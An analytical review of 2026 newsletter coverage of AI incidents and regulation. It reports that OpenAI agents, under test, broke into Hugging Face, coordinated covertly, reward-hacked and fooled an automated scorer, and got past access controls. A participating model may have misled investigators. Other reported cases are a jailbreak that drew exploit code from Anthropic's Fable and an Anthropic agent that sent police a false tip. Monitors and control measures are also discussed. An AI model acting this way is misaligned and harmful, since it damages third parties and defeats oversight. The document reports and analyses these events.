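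The comparison with an air crash still holds after these corrections. Aircraft manufacturers help crash investigators, but a public body decides what to investigate. Here, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They were satisfied that they had noted any case where OpenAI hid something important to their conclusions.

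They also admitted that, while writing the report, they knew it might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected their judgment calls about drafting and redaction. They stood by their findings. The admission helps Kahn's case more than the number of days does, because a regulator would not depend on an invitation and so would not face that pressure.

The investigators were more positive than Kahn and called the exercise "an excellent precedent". Both views are reasonable, because OpenAI was generous by the standards of a voluntary arrangement. But METR, which has documented 44 incidents of misbehavior by AI agents, wants outside experts to go further in future and be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data, The Decoder reported.

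A regulator would need a reliable way to read the evidence as well as the legal power to demand it. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

### OpenAI's response and the lessons for other companies

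OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the attack a "warning shot" and said it "should never have occurred". The post partly answers two of Kahn's questions. The first was why OpenAI did not stop the tests once it knew about the agents' message board. A team had noticed activity there in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the board. The second was why the monitoring was so poor. OpenAI had tools that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it was not running them on these tests and did not explain why.

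OpenAI had since paused some training of its newest models, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. For the most serious alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI's technical report did not include the instructions it had given the agents, and the company did not respond to Forlini's questions about the omission (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

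Kahn also wanted ordinary companies to rethink how they secure their AI agents. The summary of his issue on Fortune's website reads, "There's no substitute for access controls and network monitoring." That means limiting what an agent can reach and watching what it does on the network. OpenAI's discovery of the attack supports this advice, because its investigation began with an alert from ordinary security monitoring of unusual account activity.

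OpenAI puts more emphasis on reading the agents' reasoning. It calculated that its current system would have raised an alert more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That test favors the system, since OpenAI had improved it using what it learned from the incident. Access controls also have limits, because the agents got past OpenAI's by finding previously unknown flaws, so a company would be wise to use both access controls and monitoring of agents' reasoning.

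Most companies face a smaller risk of this kind than OpenAI did because they use finished products. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during the exam could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. But OpenAI also warned that criminals could soon use similar agents to break into systems, in which case access controls would matter even to a company with no agents of its own.

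### Do human terms mislead?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had described the agents' activity as the rise of several AI "civilizations". Critics complained that such language distracted from OpenAI's responsibility. In The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026), the columnist Parmy Olson pointed out that OpenAI had traced the attack to causes such as extreme persistence and reward hacking (earning a reward in a way the developers did not intend), not to emotion or mortality.

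Kahn agreed that people should remember that OpenAI was accountable, but he also wanted more people to be alarmed by the attack, and he thought that describing it in human terms made it easier to understand.

Kahn has a good case when it comes to the agents' coordination. They divided up work and gave one another assignments, and some refused to take part. This is hard to describe without words that normally apply to people, and OpenAI itself wrote that some agents "walked away". Such language also doesn't excuse the company, since most of Kahn's questions were about what OpenAI had failed to do.

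Describing models in human terms is more likely to mislead when the words imply a motive. Kahn called the attack "part of an elaborate cover up", which normally means hiding something from people. He explained that the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, but Greenblatt (2026) added in a summary of the full report that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". Without that detail, a reader could easily think the agents were plotting against OpenAI's staff.

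## Regulation and the release of frontier models

The newsletter had covered attempts to regulate AI for years before Kahn called for a regulator after the Hugging Face attack. Sage Lazzaro's issue of 14 March 2024 was about the European Union's AI Act, which the European Parliament had passed the day before by 523 votes to 46 (Meyer, 2024). Lazzaro wrote two more issues on regulation that May. One was about a US Senate group's plans for AI. The other, *Connecticut swings big on AI regulation* (Lazzaro, 2024), was about a state bill that collapsed when Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto. Lamont feared that the bill, which aimed to curb biased AI systems, would stifle innovation (Associated Press, 2024). Lazzaro had little patience with that kind of objection, and in September 2023 had labeled it "the innovation-over-all argument" and described investors cheering a talk that credited Silicon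 Valley's success to its distance from Washington (Fortune, 2023). Lazzaro seems to have wanted lawmakers to resist such warnings, but didn't say in that issue which rules they should pass.

Kahn argued openly for regulation on 28 May 2024, citing the $6 billion that Elon Musk's company xAI had just raised. Musk was a telling example because he had signed the letter demanding a pause in AI development only 14 months earlier. Connecticut's legislature eventually passed a broad AI law in May 2026, with Lamont's support, according to Freshfields' *Connecticut Poised to Enact One of the Nation's Most Comprehensive AI Laws* (2026). In Washington, the intervention that mattered most to the newsletter came from the executive branch, without a new law.

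### The export controls of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals.

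The order applied inside the US as well as abroad. Under American "deemed export" rules, letting a foreigner use a controlled technology counts as exporting it, so the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The cause was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the White House about it. Anthropic then had 90 minutes to take the models down, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026).

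On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a select group. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) put the group at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic said the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless requests from programmers.

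### Was this a licensing regime?

Four days after the order, Kahn (2026) argued in *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* that the US "now has a mandatory licensing regime for frontier AI" but would not admit it. He quoted Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who thought the government was using old legal powers to create "a backdoor licensing regime".

The government's own words support him. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The controls were also a license requirement, which the Commerce Department dropped after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

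But under a licensing regime, a developer normally needs permission before releasing a model, and Anthropic had released Fable without it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to hold the models back. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 faced no such controls. By mid-June, the government had shown that it could force a model off the market, but it had not required every company to apply before a release. Kahn's description was therefore a little early, though a company planning its next release would have been foolish to ignore that the government had gone beyond requests in Anthropic's case.

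### Secret and improvised rules

Kahn's second point was that nobody could know the rules. He cited Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration who had become one of its critics. Ball wrote that the requirements were secret even from the administration, which would "discover the rules spontaneously in real time as it reacts to events". Ball also thought the requirements were stricter in practice for organizations the administration disliked.

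Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) supports the complaint about secrecy. The government's letter gave no details of its national security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic is not a neutral source, but the government did not publish a standard that would show why Fable had failed and other models had passed.

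The technical evidence also makes the decision look improvised. Anthropic later tested the Amazon technique on other models and found that all of them, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Many cybersecurity experts agreed that the jailbreak offered attackers nothing new, according to Kahn, and more than 100 cyber and policy experts signed a letter defending the models as tools for finding and fixing flaws. But Anthropic's first statement was somewhat too reassuring. It mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities", while the company's later post added that Fable had written code to exploit one of them.

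The government still had a reasonable case for acting quickly. It feared that hostile users could get around Fable's safeguards, and Fable used the same underlying model as Mythos, which Anthropic itself described as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic also expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. The warning came from Amazon, which had $13 billion invested in Anthropic and therefore a strong financial reason to keep quiet. Kahn dismissed theories that Amazon wanted to sabotage the models for commercial gain, but he wanted to know exactly what Jassy had told officials.

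This argument supports a short pause better than it supports the controls the government chose. The fear of a jailbreak explains the restrictions on Fable better than those on Mythos, which had fewer safeguards to get around and went only to selected users. Nationality is also a poor guide to who might misuse a model. The order as written would have let an American criminal keep using Fable but cut off a French hospital.

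Kahn went further and called the government's use of its power "arbitrary and capricious". He linked the controls to the Pentagon's earlier decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. A court has since struck down that label, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026). The ruling makes Kahn's suspicion more plausible but doesn't prove that the June order was meant to punish Anthropic.

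His boldest prediction was that the logic of the order led "perhaps inevitably" to nationalization of frontier AI, because the most powerful models would always have military uses. The government reversed course two weeks later, which is evidence that nationalization is not inevitable, though the government could still move toward it.

### What customers learned

By 2 July the models were available again. In *Anthropic’s Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026), Kahn argued that lifting the controls could not undo all the harm, because customers now knew it could be "strategically unwise to count on these models for anything essential" and companies would at least want a fallback. He wrote that this view was especially common in Europe, but that American businesses were also talking more about open-source models, which they can run on their own computers.

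An article from the Council on Foreign Relations similarly concluded that the US had shown it was willing and able to deny foreigners access. Even David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and a frequent critic of Anthropic, warned that restricting the best American models could undercut the president's strategy, according to Axios' *AI+* (2026).

Kahn did not name a customer that had switched or say how many were considering it. Six weeks later his newsletter listed Anthropic as on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, so customers were not obviously leaving in large numbers, though a company can keep paying for Claude while preparing a replacement. The controls probably made customers more cautious, but nobody yet knows how much business this will cost.

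The most capable open-source alternatives came from China, so a Western business that adopted one risked its reputation and perhaps a future US ban. Open models' safeguards are also easy to remove, and Kahn expected one of these models to match Mythos's hacking ability within months. Controls on Fable might therefore push customers toward models that the US government could control even less.

### The voluntary rules that followed

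Anthropic responded to the episode by proposing a common way to score jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft asks four things:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond what existing tools can do?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can someone find or obtain it?

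By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first of these. If both sides had agreed on such a scale in June, they could have argued about something more precise than whether Fable was dangerous. Anthropic also promised to let the government test its most capable models before release.

The government presented its own answer, a voluntary framework, to leading AI companies at the White House on 4 August. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reported that developers could submit a model for up to 30 days before release. The framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but a source familiar with the briefing told Nolan that it did not clearly define either term. The administration did not plan to publish the framework. Under a June executive order, the tests that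 decide which models qualify may also be secret.

In June Kahn had endorsed Anthropic's wish for a process set in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", writing, "We should all want that." The August framework improves on a 90-minute deadline, but it does not rest on a new law, the public cannot read it, and its main terms are vague. Smaller labs feared that customers would prefer models with the government's approval. The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worried Washington most. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, called it "a de facto licensing regime", much as Kahn had described the June order. The label fits the framework better than it fit the order, because companies now submit models before release and know that the government can act against a model it dislikes.

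Two weeks later Kahn defended licensing itself. Sacks had accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of seeking "regulatory capture", rules so demanding that only Anthropic could easily meet them. *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Kahn, 2026) reports Amodei's reply that many of the rules Anthropic favored exempted smaller companies or less capable models. Kahn did not think licensing had to lead to capture. Over the summer he consistently objected to secret licensing but was willing to accept open licensing.

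### The executives' dispute

By September the AI companies were arguing in public about whether there should be new rules. Nolan set out the main positions in the 17 September issue.

| Executive | Position |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Companies should slow down where necessary, agree on safety standards and admit independent evaluators |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Broadly agreed with Amodei and promised to have evaluators inside OpenAI |
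| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Proposed an oversight body funded by the industry, modeled partly on the one for US brokerage firms |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Customers and the threat of lawsuits already give companies strong reasons to be safe |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Safety and speed do not conflict, and the industry needs no new laws |
| Aidan Gomez, Cohere | Wanted mandatory transparency and independent testing, but not rules shaped by a few dominant labs |

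Nolan didn't have room to explain the details of Amodei's plan. Kahn had reported two days earlier that it called for a coordinated slowdown or pause among frontier labs in democratic countries. In some cases the labs would need an exemption from antitrust law, which normally limits cooperation between competitors. Cohere, a smaller Canadian lab, focused on the exemption and warned that the result could be "a cartel by any other name".

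Nolan introduced the dispute as a "culture war" with Amodei and Altman on one side and Zuckerberg and Huang on the other. Cohere fits neither side. Its chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, told Nolan that "we absolutely need regulation" but objected to a few labs both building the technology and setting the rules. Hassabis is also hard to place, since he wanted oversight but proposed that the industry pay for it. In August, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) had drawn a more useful line between executives who thought safety came from spreading powerful AI and those who wanted to contain it.

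Nolan did not say who was right, but the choice of material favored Cohere. Amodei's and Altman's proposals share one paragraph, while Cohere's objections take up six and include the only interview. After presenting Zuckerberg's public case, Nolan cited a Wall Street Journal report that Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk had each contacted Trump to oppose Hassabis's plan. They worried that it would give OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind more power, which is close to Cohere's complaint. Trump did not go ahead with the plan. Readers learn from this that the dispute was also a contest for influence, and that the opponents of regulation had won at least once.

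Zuckerberg's argument needed more scrutiny than it got. He claimed that people would abandon agents that behave badly, and that Meta had delayed its own agent, Muse, for several months to work on safety and security. But Hugging Face, the main victim of OpenAI's agents in July, was not using them, so it could not punish OpenAI by leaving. Victims in that position have to rely on lawsuits, and how well those work depends on what the law requires a victim to prove.

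Kahn would probably have made this kind of objection himself. In the June issue he told readers which theories made "little sense to me" and where he had "a great deal of sympathy" for Anthropic, then invited them to reply. Nolan relied mostly on interviews, unnamed sources and other outlets' reporting. This helped in the August issue, when a source supplied details of a framework that the public could not read. But readers have to infer Nolan's view from who gets the most space, while Kahn's method makes his reasoning and his mistakes easier to check.

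### October: disclosure and liability

Kahn (2026) continued both stories in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, published on 13 October. An Anthropic research agent had tried to fill in US visa applications and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic reported this only months later, apparently because it had just found out from its logs. The White House then ordered frontier AI companies to disclose any known incidents of this kind immediately and to help repair the damage.

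Kahn called this the closest the administration had come to "actually mandating anything from the AI labs", and wrote that it had presented everything before then as voluntary. This contradicts his June issue, because the export controls were a binding order and he had called the resulting system "mandatory". His October description fits the August framework but leaves out the export controls, which had made companies take that framework seriously.

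The issue's main subject was strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm it causes even if the harm was neither careless nor intended. Kahn compared it to the law in many places that holds a tiger's owner responsible for anyone the tiger hurts. Strict liability would make Zuckerberg's argument somewhat stronger, because Hugging Face would not have to prove that OpenAI had been negligent. But Kahn saw serious drawbacks. Strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source development, and might push AI companies to compete with their own customers. Developers would also still decide whether to release a model, and compensation afterward offers little protection against a disaster that causes more damage than the company could afford to pay for.
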